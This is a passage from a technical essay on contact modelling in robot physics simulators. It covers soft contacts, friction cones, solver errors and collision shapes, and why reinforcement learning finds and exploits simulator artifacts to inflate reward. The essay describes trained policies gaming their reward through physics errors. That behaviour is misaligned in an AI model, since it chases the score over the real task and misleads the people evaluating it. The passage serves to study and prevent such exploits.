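The margin assumes a damping ratio near 1. A lower ratio stiffens the spring without changing timeconst, so checking timeconst alone does not reveal the change. With timeconst at the permitted 2h and dampratio at 0.25, the same body would leave at four times its arrival speed. A user who lowers dampratio to get more bounce should also raise timeconst.

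The rule doesn't apply to the direct format, which has no timeconst. GitHub user caba0404 described the consequences in *Minimizing Energy Loss in High-Impact Simulations with Joint Limits in MuJoCo*, a discussion about tensegrity robots, which are structures of rods and cables. The user wanted impacts to conserve energy and had set solref to "-1/h² 0" with an impedance of 0.999, but energy still fell at impacts. Raising the stiffness too far made the total energy increase when the robot hit the ground, and the user suspected a numerical instability from an overly stiff contact.

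The report is one person's account in a thread marked unanswered, but the arithmetic makes the gain plausible. Under semi-implicit Euler, an undamped contact with a stiffness of 1/h² returns a body at exactly its arrival speed, whatever the body's height at the start of the last free step. At 3/h², still within the stability limit of 4/h², the body can leave at about half to twice its arrival speed. These numbers do not carry over directly to the user's simulation, because it used fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the forces four times per step.

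The rule still applies with MuJoCo's implicit and implicitfast integrators, which handle damping in joints and motors implicitly, but not contact forces. MuJoCo's developers say that including contact forces is complicated and that numerical tests showed little benefit.

Integrators can also add energy. MuJoCo 3.7.0, released in April 2026, introduced a method for spinning free bodies that conserved their energy in empty space. The method treated external forces as constant during each step, which created energy when there were contacts. The developers restricted it in May and replaced it in July, according to MuJoCo's release notes. A policy trained on a spinning object that spring could have learned from physics that existed for only a few weeks, which is a good reason to record the engine version with a trained policy.

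### Slow slip

MuJoCo's friction is soft as well. In the sliding directions, no distance measures how far a body has strayed from where it should be, so the spring term disappears and only the damper remains:

a_ref = −b v

The contact resists sliding speed but has no memory of where the object was. If a steady load pulls sideways, the object creeps at a speed that makes a_c zero:

v = (1 − d) a_u / (d b) = (1 − d) a_u · timeconst / 2

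For a cube held against gravity by friction at one contact, with the same settings, this formula gives a downward sliding speed of about 5 mm/s, or 5 cm in ten seconds. A real cube would stay where it is, because the force is well inside the friction cone. Two fingers share the load and halve the speed. Squeezing harder has no effect in this idealised formula, because it doesn't include the normal force.

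Creep usually lowers a policy's reward because held objects slide out of the hand. A policy could also exploit creep, for instance by letting an object slip into position at a steady rate that a real grip would not produce.

To reduce slip, MuJoCo's developers recommend round friction cones, a large value of impratio (a setting that makes friction harder relative to the normal force), and the Newton solver (a numerical method unrelated to the Newton engine) with a very small tolerance. If that is not enough, a pass called NoSlip recalculates the friction forces with R set to zero in those directions. This usually stops the slip, but the result no longer solves a well-defined optimisation problem, and the developers have seen it cause instabilities when several contacts interact. The Genesis simulator has the same option. Genesis' *rigid options* recommends setting it to 5 for manipulation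 tasks or where slip is a big problem, but warns that the pass is experimental and slows the simulation.

### Pushing apart, and the case for softness

Unlike an ideal rigid contact, a MuJoCo contact can push on bodies that are already separating, as it did on the released cube for the first 20 milliseconds. An object also cannot begin to slip without also moving a little in the normal direction, and friction may remove less energy than it should.

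MuJoCo's developers concede that these effects would be undesirable between rigid bodies, though small. They argue that the same effects make contact between soft bodies more realistic. A compressed rubber pad pushes on an object while the object moves away, and an object resting in a soft surface should rise slightly when something pushes it sideways.

Soft contact also lets MuJoCo compute the forces behind any recorded movement, which is useful for fitting a model to data and for planning. A robot that pushes against a rigid wall doesn't move, whether it pushes with 5 newtons or 50, so nobody can recover the force from the motion. With soft contact, the robot sinks deeper into the wall the harder it pushes, so MuJoCo can calculate the force from the depth.

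MuJoCo's soft contacts give way under load as rubber does, but how far they compress and how much energy they return depend on the settings. A real pad that behaves like a linear spring compresses a hundred times further under 5 kg than under 50 g, while MuJoCo's default contact sinks equally far under both. A springy pad would also return far more than 5 percent of the energy stored in it. The compression and the energy return could both be adjusted for a particular object, but a setting fitted to one mass will be wrong for another. MuJoCo also leaves out the time a material takes to regain its shape. If a finger presses into real foam, pulls back quickly and presses again, the foam is still dented, but MuJoCo treats it as fully recovered. Even a contact fitted to measurements becomes unreliable when a policy squeezes the object much harder than it was squeezed in the measurements.

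### A frozen estimate of inertia

The softness matrix R depends on Âᵢ, an estimate of how easily a force at the contact accelerates the bodies. MuJoCo calculates this estimate once, when it compiles the model, with the robot in its initial pose. The estimate averages over directions and ignores how the joints couple the bodies. But an arm is much easier to push in some directions than in others, and these differences change as the arm moves.

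For a single contact, the impedance the simulation actually applies is A / (A + R). If the nominal value is 0.95, the applied impedance rises to about 0.995 when the true A is ten times the estimate and falls to 0.66 when it is a tenth of the estimate. The same model file can therefore give a robot harder contacts in some poses than in others, so a policy can change the hardness of a contact by changing the robot's pose.

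MuJoCo's developers say these errors are usually modest, but they can become large in long chains of joints far from the initial pose. In severe cases the estimate is close to zero, so R nearly vanishes and the contact becomes almost perfectly rigid. The optimisation then loses the term that kept its answer unique, and the simulation can diverge.

When MuJoCo detects positions, velocities or accelerations that are invalid or unacceptably large, it resets the state and issues a warning. Training code that does not check for the warning may record the sudden return to the starting pose as an ordinary step, along with any reward it produces.

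Since version 3.9.0, users can turn on a flag called diagexact, which computes the exact diagonal of A in the current pose. This removes all the errors in the estimate but adds a modest amount of computing time. The flag is off by default, so existing models keep the frozen value unless someone turns it on.

### The discrete integrator

In September 2026, MuJoCo gained an integrator called discrete, which addresses the timestep problem directly. It finds the contact forces and the new velocity in a single calculation and evaluates each contact's spring and damper at the end of the step. Springs in joints and the position feedback of motors go into the same calculation, through an effective inertia of

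M + h D + h² K

where D contains the damping and K the stiffness of these parts. A stiff spring or motor therefore acts like extra inertia and can't overreact within one step.

According to MuJoCo's documentation, contacts remain stable for any solref at any timestep. Joint springs and position-controlled motors stay stable at timesteps far beyond the limit of h = 2/ω, which matters for robots trained with stiff position control.

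A stable contact can still cause a rebound. An extremely stiff contact pushes hard enough to remove the whole overlap in one timestep h. If a body arrives at speed c and sinks a distance c h, removing that overlap takes an outward speed of c, so the body bounces back as fast as it came. The refsafe flag has a new meaning here to prevent this. If timeconst × dampratio is below h, the engine substitutes the stiffest spring that produces no rebound at that timestep. This product is the inverse of the natural frequency, so the new check also catches low damping ratios that the old one misses. With refsafe off and a timestep of 2 ms, a very stiff contact would still eject an object from a 5 mm overlap at up to 2.5 m/s.

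The side effect is extra damping, which grows with the ratio of h to timeconst. The undamped cube that left at 0.41 m/s in continuous time would leave at about 0.38 m/s with a 2 ms timestep and at 0.20 m/s with a 20 ms timestep. A contact fitted to a bouncy material will therefore bounce too little at a long timestep, and a policy trained on it would have to cope with objects that bounce more on the real robot.

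The developers recommend the discrete integrator for models in which stiff springs, position-controlled motors or strong damping interact with contacts, and implicitfast for most other models. They describe the discrete integrator as under active development, and it does not yet support some combinations of soft bodies and solvers.

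## Errors from solvers, friction and collision shapes

MuJoCo softens the ideal contact laws to make them easier to solve. Other engines change different parts of the laws, and each change produces its own artifacts. Under any contact rule, errors also arise when the solver stops too early or when simple collision shapes replace complicated ones.

### What each formulation gives up

Le Lidec and colleagues classify the common formulations by which of three ideal laws they keep: the Signorini condition (surfaces don't push on each other once they separate), Coulomb's law (the friction cone is round) and maximum dissipation (friction directly opposes slip). "Complementarity" in a formulation's name means that at least one of two quantities, such as the gap and the contact force, must be zero.

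| Formulation | Keeps | Gives up | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Signorini condition | Round cone, friction directly against the slip | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART |
| Cone complementarity | Coulomb's law, maximum dissipation | Signorini condition during sliding | MuJoCo, Drake |
| RaiSim's model | Signorini condition, Coulomb's law | Friction directly against the slip | RaiSim |
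| Nonlinear complementarity | All three | Convexity, and with it reliable solving | Dojo |

Linear complementarity replaces the friction cone with a pyramid, usually one with four sides. The two sideways components of the friction force then have separate limits:

|λₓ| ≤ μ λₙ and |λᵧ| ≤ μ λₙ

When a solver limits friction separately along two perpendicular axes, both components can reach their limits at once, so friction along a diagonal can be √2 times the Coulomb limit. With μ = 0.5, the effective coefficient along the diagonal is then 0.71.

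The pyramid also bends the path of a sliding object. Suppose a block with μ = 0.5 slides at 1 m/s, 10 degrees away from the x-axis. The force that removes the most energy lies at a corner of the pyramid, so friction decelerates the block at 4.9 m/s² along both x and y. The y-velocity, initially 0.17 m/s, reaches zero after 35 milliseconds, and the block then slides parallel to the x-axis. A real block would slow down in a straight line. Le Lidec and colleagues saw the same kind of error when they sent a cube straight across a plane and it drifted sideways.

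A walking policy could exploit the friction pyramid by running along a diagonal or by turning its feet to the angle with the most grip. A pyramid with more sides reduces the error but takes more computation. The table's division isn't absolute, because MuJoCo supports a round cone but defaults to a pyramid inside that cone, so friction is weakest along the diagonals.

Cone complementarity keeps the round cone and turns the contact problem into a convex one. Its rule for each contact is that the force and the velocity at the contact are perpendicular:

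λₙ vₙ + λₜ · vₜ = 0

During sliding, friction has its full size μ λₙ and points against vₜ, so the second term equals −μ λₙ ‖vₜ‖. For any non-zero force this gives

vₙ = μ ‖vₜ‖

A sliding contact therefore pushes the bodies apart at a speed proportional to the slip. Suppose a rigid block starts to slide at 1 m/s with μ = 0.5. If the contact gives it an upward velocity P, friction reduces its sliding speed by μP. The upward velocity is μ times the remaining sliding speed, so P = μ(1 − μP), which gives P = 0.4 m/s. In one step, the block slows to 0.8 m/s and gains enough upward velocity to rise about 8 mm. The contact hasn't created energy, because the block loses a fifth of its kinetic energy in that step, but a real block would keep sliding on the surface.

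The cube in Le Lidec and colleagues' test also bounced, and its energy clearly differed from the exact solution. In steady sliding, the force acts across a gap of h μ ‖vₜ‖, where h is the timestep, μ the friction coefficient and vₜ the sliding velocity. For this block, the gap is 0.5 mm at a one-millisecond timestep. The error therefore shrinks with the timestep and the sliding speed, and in MuJoCo and Drake it also depends on how soft the contacts are. Le Lidec and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether the error rules out the model for robotics. A policy could use the gap to drag a foot over small bumps that would trip a real robot.

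RaiSim removes the lift by forcing the normal velocity of a sliding contact to zero, but friction then no longer points directly against the slip and removes too little energy. In a test with a cube under a steadily growing pull, the cube slid faster than it should have. A policy rewarded for pushing objects far, or for skidding, would get some of its reward from the missing friction. RaiSim must also guess whether each contact will stick, slide or separate before it computes the forces, and a wrong guess can keep its solver from reaching a solution.

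Only the full nonlinear problem reproduced the expected energy loss in the sliding test. Dojo, a simulator built to supply derivatives for optimisation, tries to solve this problem directly. But the general-purpose methods that Le Lidec and colleagues tried on the problem are not guaranteed to reach a solution. They conclude that every current approach compromises on accuracy, robustness or speed.

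An exact solution would still inherit any errors in the ideal laws. In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm strike 3D-printed blocks and recorded the results with motion capture. A small neural network, trained on MuJoCo collisions and then adjusted to a few real ones, predicted the blocks' motion better than MuJoCo did. *CLASH* attributes MuJoCo's error to effects that the simulator doesn't model. The experiment didn't include a nonlinear solver, so it can't show how much of the error one would have removed.

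### Solvers that stop early

ODE, Bullet, PhysX and DART have all used projected Gauss–Seidel as a default solver. The method solves for the force at one contact at a time, holding the other forces fixed, and repeats this over all the contacts until the forces settle or it reaches an iteration limit.

This works badly when a heavy body rests on a light one. On the first pass, the ground supports only the light body, because the solver hasn't yet found the load from above. The contact between the two bodies then supplies roughly the weight of the light body. Each further pass adds about the same amount again. For a light mass m under a heavy mass M, the share of the heavy body's weight that the solver supports after n passes is

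1 − (1 + m/M)⁻ⁿ

Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube and allowed solvers up to 10,000 passes. By this formula, a solver that starts from zero supports about 1 percent of the heavy cube's weight after that many passes. The solvers that treat contacts one at a time, including their version of RaiSim's, reached the limit and produced unrealistic motion. Methods that treat all the contacts together, including the Newton's method that MuJoCo and Drake use, handled the stack.

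Mass ratios of 100 are ordinary in robot tasks, though none reaches a million. If 5 kg of robot arm leans on a 50 g cube, the contact force computed after 50 solver passes supports only 39 percent of the load. The arm keeps sinking into the cube, and correcting the overlap may later launch the cube, as described earlier for Baumgarte stabilisation.

Most engines reduce this problem with warm starting, which begins each timestep's solve from the previous timestep's forces. Under a constant load, ten timesteps of 50 solver passes each leave less than 1 percent of the shortfall. Warm starting helps much less when the load changes quickly. A policy could therefore find that a sudden jab pushes a finger into or through an object when steady pressure would not.

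Stopping the solver early also weakens friction, because the friction limit depends on a normal force that the solver hasn't finished computing. A hand may then drop an object it should be able to hold. This usually lowers the policy's reward, though tasks that involve sliding an object under a heavy load would become easier.

### Forces that cancel out

Gauss–Seidel can also return the wrong contact forces even when the motion is right. A cube resting on four corners needs no friction if nothing pushes it sideways. But the solver may return 3 newtons to the left at one corner and 3 newtons to the right at another, as if something were stretching the cube. These forces cancel, so the cube stays still.

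Le Lidec and colleagues call these "internal forces" and found them in every method that treats contacts one at a time. The forces disappeared once the cube began to slide under the full nonlinear model, but persisted under RaiSim's model. Methods that treat the contacts together mostly avoided them, though nobody has proved that these methods always will.

Internal forces don't change the motion in a single rigid simulation, so they can't increase a reward based only on positions and speeds, but they can increase one based on contact forces. If a designer rewards firm fingertip contact, for example, a policy may learn a posture for which the solver happens to compute large opposing forces. A policy that reads simulated touch sensors could also learn to rely on values that no real sensor would produce.

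### A quadruped on easy and difficult ground

Le Lidec and colleagues tested how much these differences matter for a robot by simulating Solo-12, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, with several contact models. They controlled it with a model-predictive controller, which repeatedly replans a short way ahead from the robot's current state.

On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed, because its feet mostly stuck to the floor and the models differ mainly in how they treat sliding. On bumpy ground with a roughness of 10 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robot's speed under cone complementarity and RaiSim's model differed significantly from its speed under the nonlinear model. Even the nonlinear solver sometimes reached its iteration limit before finding an accurate solution.

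The flat-ground result suggests that an ordinary walking gait may not need very accurate contact physics. It doesn't show that a learned policy is safe on flat ground, because this controller had no reward to gain from slipping, whereas training might produce a policy that slips to increase its reward. The test also didn't include a real robot, so it measures disagreement between models rather than their error.

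There are other reasons to treat Le Lidec and colleagues' results with caution. They tested their own versions of all the solvers, which isolates the contact method but leaves out improvements in the released engines. For instance, their version of Drake's solver uses a simpler search for the step length. They also disclose links to two of the software libraries their test code depends on.

### A grasp at different timesteps

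*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared complete physics engines. Its hardest test used a simulated arm and hand with 35 joint axes, modelled on the Shadow Hand. The hand had to grasp a capsule and hold it while the arm swung about. The researchers repeatedly doubled the timestep and recorded the largest one at which the capsule was still in the hand at the end.

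| Engine | Largest workable timestep |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| ODE | 0.25 ms |
| Bullet | 0.031 ms |

MuJoCo's timestep was 512 times Bullet's. Each value is accurate only to a factor of two, so the true ratio could be from about 250 to 1,000. Every engine held the capsule at a small enough timestep, so the grasp was possible under all of their contact models. With longer steps, Erez and colleagues write, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model".

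Erez and colleagues disclose that they developed MuJoCo, and details of their set-up may have favoured it. MuJoCo used its built-in implicit damping in the finger joints. They wrote their own controllers for ODE and Bullet, and gave Bullet explicit damping although they thought its built-in method was probably more stable. Some of the 500-fold difference may therefore come from the joints rather than the contacts. Damping alone probably doesn't explain ODE's result, because experience from a DARPA robotics competition suggested that ODE would struggle with time steps above 1 ms even with implicit damping. All of these engines have changed since 2015, so the table can't be used to judge their current versions.

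Erez and colleagues also measured how far each engine's motion at longer timesteps departed from its own motion at 1/64 ms. MuJoCo was the most consistent. Le Lidec and colleagues later found that the cone model MuJoCo uses was more sensitive to the timestep than the alternatives when a cube slid across a plane. The findings are compatible because Erez and colleagues tested whole engines on complicated mechanisms, while Le Lidec and colleagues isolated a sliding contact. Neither measurement shows which engine is closer to reality, since an engine can be consistent across timesteps and still compute friction incorrectly.

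A policy gets no reward for holding a capsule that drops. But a policy trained at such a timestep might learn to clamp objects much harder than necessary, or to scoop them up instead of gripping them.

### Why published depths are hard to compare

Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022), who developed Dojo, dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a flat floor in Dojo and in MuJoCo. The feet sank into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed a tiny distance above it in Dojo. The test shows that Dojo prevents overlap much more strictly, as its formulation requires.

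MuJoCo has no characteristic overlap depth, because the depth depends on the contact settings. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 robot-hand methods, makes the general point that overlap depth reflects the chosen contact softness rather than the engine.

*ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a contact engine of the same name for graphics processors, which computes each contact force from a formula instead of solving for all the forces together. Borse and colleagues dropped 125 simple shapes, each about 5 cm across, onto a box and averaged the overlap over all contacts. The average was 1.7 mm in MuJoCo Warp, MuJoCo's version for graphics processors. In ComFree-Sim it ranged from 0.9 to 3.9 mm depending on two global settings, so a comparison could have favored either engine. The paper's text says that a larger stiffness setting deepens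 the overlap, but its table shows the reverse.

An average can also obscure the deep overlaps that matter most for exploitation. For MuJoCo Warp, the mean was 1.7 mm but the standard deviation was 4.9 mm, so some contacts must have been far deeper than the mean. If overlap raised a policy's reward, training would push the policy toward those deep contacts.

Published penetration depths may not come from the trained behaviour. Abuelsamen found that none of the robot-hand papers reporting how far a hand sinks into an object had measured this depth in the physics that produced the motion. One method, for instance, rejects a planned two-handed grasp if the total overlap exceeds 1.5 mm, but this check does not measure how deeply the fingers sink once a policy starts to squeeze.

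### Fast objects and thin walls

A simulator that checks for collisions once per timestep can miss some of them. An object of width w can pass through a wall of thickness t undetected if it travels further than w + t between checks, because it can be clear of the wall on one side at one check and on the other side at the next. For a 10 mm ball, a 2 mm plate and a 2 ms timestep, this becomes possible above 6 m/s.

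The ball can get through at half that speed. Above 3 m/s, a single step can carry it more than (w + t)/2 = 6 mm deep. The engine normally separates overlapping shapes along the shortest way out, which past that depth is on the far side, so the contact force pushes the ball through the plate.

A finger pressing slowly may also push the ball through a metal plate. By the depth formula for MuJoCo's default contact, a load of about 1.2 newtons, little more than it takes to lift an apple, would sink a 4 g steel ball 10 mm across past the 6 mm point.

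A policy rewarded for getting an object into a closed box could learn to throw it through the side or squeeze it through the lid. Rewards for reaching a place behind a door, or for scoring a goal against a thin barrier, can encourage similar behaviour. PhysX and Bullet offer continuous collision detection, which checks an object's path between updates, but users have to turn it on. It can't stop steady pressure from forcing an object through a wall, because the engine has already detected that collision. Thicker collision shapes help in both cases, but they make the simulated walls thicker than the real ones.

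### Hollows that become solid

Collision detection needs convex shapes, and the simplest way to get them is to replace each object with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. A bowl then becomes a solid with a flat top, while a mug loses its cavity and its handle becomes a solid fin.

A convex hull fills in an object's hollows, which can make a task impossible, such as putting a spoon into a mug. It can also make a task easier. A ball placed on a bowl rests at the height of the rim, where a success test that checks only horizontal position will count it as inside. A policy can lift the mug by pinching the filled-in handle like a board or pushing against the inside of the loop, where the fingers would meet only air on a real mug.

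Designers can split a hollow object into several convex pieces, but this introduces other errors. If 16 flat faces approximate a round hole of 10 mm radius and their edges lie on the true circle, the middle of each face is 0.19 mm too close to the centre. A peg with a clearance of 0.1 mm won't fit. Enlarging the hole lets the peg in but adds free space at the corners, and a policy may learn to depend on that extra space.

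Inaccurate collision shapes may also have contributed to failures on a real robot. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to turn a 7 cm cube in the low-cost LEAP robot hand. In ten trials on the real hand, it completed between 1 and 27 rotations before failing, with a median of 3.5. It failed most often because the cube became wedged between the fingers and the palm. Zakka and colleagues suggest that more accurate collision shapes and better camera coverage might help. This looks like a modelling error rather than an exploit, since nothing suggests that the policy earned extra reward from the inaccurate shapes.

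Comparisons of contact solvers provide little evidence about errors from mesh collisions. Erez and colleagues used only spheres, capsules and a flat floor because they thought mesh collisions deserved a separate study.

### Limits on the number of contacts

Physics engines that run on GPUs usually reserve memory for contacts before the simulation starts. If a scene produces more contacts than fit in that memory, the engine drops some. For example, if there is room for 24 contacts, six boxes that each rest on four corners fill it, and a seventh box may get no support and fall through the floor.

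MJX, a version of MuJoCo written in the programming framework JAX, must fix the size of every array in advance. As Zakka and colleagues explain, its computing time therefore depends on how many contacts are possible in the scene, even if only a few are active. Users can save time by lowering the limit on contacts or by switching off collisions between parts that they don't expect to meet. But a policy may bring those parts together. If users have switched off collisions between two fingers, for example, the policy can pass one finger through the other to reach a better grip.

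A policy could also exploit the contact limit by creating many contacts at once. If a hand clenches its fingers around a pile of small objects, the engine may drop the contact between an object and the wall of its container. How consistently this happens depends on the engine. If thousands of simulated robots share one contact list, which contacts the engine drops may depend on what the other robots are doing, and that would make the exploit harder to learn.

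### One framework, several kinds of contact

A framework such as Isaac Lab supplies robots, tasks and training code but takes its physics from a separate engine. Borse and colleagues group Isaac Lab with other platforms built on engines such as PhysX, MJX and MuJoCo Warp. Isaac Lab began with PhysX, but NVIDIA has also developed a version that runs on Newton, so knowing that a policy was trained in Isaac Lab is no longer enough to identify the contact model.

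In Newton, the contact model depends on the solver, so naming the simulator alone doesn't identify it. The semi-implicit solver uses penalty contact, while the MuJoCo solver uses soft constraints. Switching solvers may change how deep objects sink into each other, how they rebound and how they slide, even when the robot, task and reward stay the same.

A MuJoCo-style model file can cause similar confusion. ComFree-Sim accepts the same interface as MuJoCo Warp and uses the same five default numbers for the impedance curve. But for speed, it computes each contact independently and replaces the round friction cone with flat faces. When Borse and colleagues used the two engines to plan the movements of a real LEAP hand, ComFree-Sim raised the success rate by an average of 27 percentage points over eight tasks. They attribute the gain to faster planning, because successful attempts were about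 as accurate with either engine. A policy trained with ComFree-Sim could still learn from different artifacts than one trained with MuJoCo Warp on the same file.

This ambiguity is fairly new in research on robot hands. In a survey, Abuelsamen found no paper from before 2025 that used Isaac Lab or its companion Isaac Sim. Most of the simulation-trained methods in the survey used the older Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX. In the part of 2026 the survey covers, four papers used the newer tools and two used Isaac Gym. To reproduce the contact physics behind a new result, a reader needs to know the engine and its version, the solver, the timestep, the limit on solver passes and the collision shapes.

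## Why reward optimisation finds the artifacts

A training algorithm compares policies by their simulated return, so height gained from a contact launch earns the same credit as height gained from a good grip. Errors in the physics raise some policies' scores and lower others', and training keeps the policies with high scores. The errors that affect the final policy therefore tend to be ones that raise its score.

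### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They consider training in several simulators with different physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in a simulator with physical parameters ξ. Training draws n sets of physical parameters and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

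Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The bias is

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)]

where both maxima are over θ. The first term is the score that the best policy for each sample gets on that sample, averaged over all samples. The second is the best return that any single policy could average over all the physical parameters that might occur. The bias can't be negative, because the first term allows a different policy for every sample and the second requires one policy for all of them.

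Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a passenger in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who wants to be thrown as low as possible and can adjust only the spring. In a simplified version, the height in metres is (θ − x)², where θ is the spring setting, x is 1 on Mars and −1 on Venus, and the planets are equally likely. If all the training samples come from Mars, the best setting is θ = 1 and the predicted height is zero. The same setting throws the passenger 4 metres up on Venus, so the true average across both planets is 2 metres. If the planet is unknown, the best setting is θ = 0, which gives 1 metre on both.

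Muratore and colleagues define simulation optimisation bias as the 1 metre between the prediction and the best possible average. The chosen setting is also 1 metre worse than the best one, so the passenger does 2 metres worse than predicted. In a wider sense, the bias is this whole difference between a policy's score in the simulator that selected it and its true performance. In the simplified example, this wider bias falls to 2/n metres when training samples n planets. In the original example, where gravity and spring stiffness also differ, the narrower bias is still about 0.9 metres with 30 samples.

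### The best of many noisy scores

The same bias appears whenever someone ranks options by imperfect estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described it for business decisions. Suppose that ten policies each have a true return of 100, and that each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 5. Each policy's score is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores is too high on average because it usually belongs to a policy with a favourable error.

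Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's result that the best of 10 equal options is overrated by 1.54σ on average. Here that makes the winning score about 107.7. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected maximum of n standard normal values:

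(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The formula gives 3.24 for 1,000 candidates, so the winner scores about 116.2. It gives 4.87 for a million. If the errors are independent and normal, making the first search 100,000 times larger roughly triples the overestimate.

Ben-Haim also proves that the winner's expected error can't be negative, even when the candidates differ in quality. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, and its true value is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's error, which averages zero. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because luck then decides the winner less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) revised their figures for that case in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* but confirmed the pattern.

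### How contact errors differ from noise

A simulator's errors are correlated across policies. If simulated gravity is too weak, every lifting policy scores too high, and the ranking hardly changes. The shared part of the error makes all the scores wrong, but only the part that differs between policies affects which one wins. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.75, selecting the best of 1,000 overrates it by 1.6σ, compared with 3.2σ if the errors were independent.

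Contact errors also recur. A policy that launches a block off a table will launch it again when the researcher reruns it with new random numbers, because the same contact rule applies in every run, whereas a policy that won by luck will usually score lower. Averaging over a thousand episodes therefore gives a very precise estimate of the policy's score in the simulator, but that score still includes the contact error. Sampling more sets of masses and friction coefficients doesn't help either if the launch occurs with all of them. The bias that Muratore and colleagues describe shrinks with more samples because they assume that the real system is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. That assumption fails when every simulated table launches the block, because a real table would not.

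Most policies never trigger a particular artifact, but a few gain a lot of reward from it. Suppose that one in 1,000 randomly chosen policies launches the block and earns 50 extra points by doing so. A search over 10 candidates has a 1 percent chance of including such a policy, a search over 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and a search over 10,000 is almost certain to include one. The overestimate jumps to 50 points when the search finds such a policy, instead of rising gradually with the size of the search. Reinforcement learning can find one with far fewer candidates, because it builds each policy from the previous one and can improve a weak launch step by step.

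### From a chance launch to a habit

A policy in training varies its actions at random so that the algorithm can compare their results. Suppose one variation presses the block into the table and launches it. The return is higher than usual, so the update makes the pressing movement more likely. The next batch of episodes contains more launches, which strengthen the next update.

A policy with a single adjustable number z is enough to show how this develops. The policy tries to launch the block with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and otherwise tries to lift it. Gradient ascent on the expected return, with step size α, changes z by

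α p (1 − p) (R_launch − R_lift)

at each update, where the two R's are the average returns of the two behaviours. The factor p makes learning slow at first, because a policy learns little from an action that it hardly ever tries. If α times the difference in return is 1, p takes about 900 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1 percent and another 95 to reach 10 percent. It then needs only 27 more to reach 90 percent. A researcher watching the average return would see almost no change for most of the training and then a sudden improvement, which could easily pass for a breakthrough in lifting. Real policies have many thousands of parameters and noisy updates, so the counts are only illustrative.

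Parallel training makes early discovery of an artifact more likely. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a launch, 16 robots making one attempt each per update will produce at least one launch in about 2 percent of updates. With 4,000 robots, that rises to about 98 percent.

Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts the return from a given state and action. After a few launches, the critic may predict high returns whenever the hand presses on the block. The policy can then learn to press even in episodes that end without a launch.

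The training data change along with the policy. Once 90 percent of attempts are launches, only a tenth of the data involve lifting, and the policy's grip may stop improving or get worse. Meanwhile, the policy tries many small variations of the launch. As the earlier example showed, a millimetre's difference in height can more than triple the exit speed. Some variations will happen to hit the better height, and the updates can then make the policy hit it more often.

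### Conditions for an exploit

A policy can learn to exploit an artifact only if the robot can reach it during training. The motors must be strong enough to press the block into the table, and the random variations in the robot's actions must sometimes produce that movement. An artifact that needs five unlikely movements in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 100, would appear on average once in ten billion attempts. The Lego-stacking arm from the first section was similarly unlikely to complete its intended task by chance.

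The artifact must also be repeatable. If a launch depends on numerical details that change from run to run, it produces only an occasional high-reward episode, and the algorithm has nothing consistent to reinforce.

The policy needs observations accurate enough to give it some control over the artifact. If a launch requires the block's height to be right to within a millimetre and the simulated camera has an error of a centimetre, the policy can't aim for it. The policy may still benefit if launches add energy on average, as they did for the earlier block at the 2 ms timestep. It also has less need to aim when starting positions are nearly identical, because one fixed movement works every time.

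Finally, exploiting the artifact must yield more reward than not exploiting it, which depends on the reward function. Suppose the robot should raise a block by 20 cm in an episode that lasts 5 seconds. In a successful lift, the robot raises the block at a steady speed for one second, then holds it for the remaining four. A block launched by the artifact at 2.6 m/s rises 34 cm and falls back to its starting height about half a second after launch.

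| Reward | Lift and hold | One launch |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height during the episode | 20 cm | 34 cm |
| Average height over the episode | 18 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Time spent within 2 cm of the target height | 4.1 s | 0.05 s |

A reward for the greatest height favours the launch, while rewards for average height and for time near the target favour the lift. However, a policy that could launch the block again at every landing would beat the lift on average height, because the block averages about 23 cm while in the air. A reward for time near the target is harder to exploit, since even a launch that peaked exactly at the top of the 4 cm band would stay inside it for only 0.18 seconds. If the reward also requires the block to be nearly still, launching earns almost no reward.

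The artifact's reward should be compared with what the policy can earn when it discovers the artifact, which may be very little early in training. A robot that can't yet grip the block averages a height of zero, and a single launch raises that average to 2.4 cm. The policy can therefore learn to launch the block first, even when the reward is average height. It may switch to lifting later, but only if it still tries to lift often enough to learn that lifting earns more reward.

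### Softer contact and easier learning

Softening the contact can make the intended task easier to learn. When a hand is a centimetre from a brick, small changes in the hand's motion normally have no effect on the brick, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. If contact forces act across the gap, those changes move the brick a little and provide a gradient.

MuJoCo has a setting called contact override for this purpose. It temporarily replaces the contact settings of the whole model so that contacts can act from a distance early in an optimisation. MuJoCo's developers recommend reducing the effect later to make the final solution physically realistic. While the override is on, a hand can push a brick without touching it, and a policy can collect reward for doing so. If training stops before the effect has gone, the policy may depend on this artifact.

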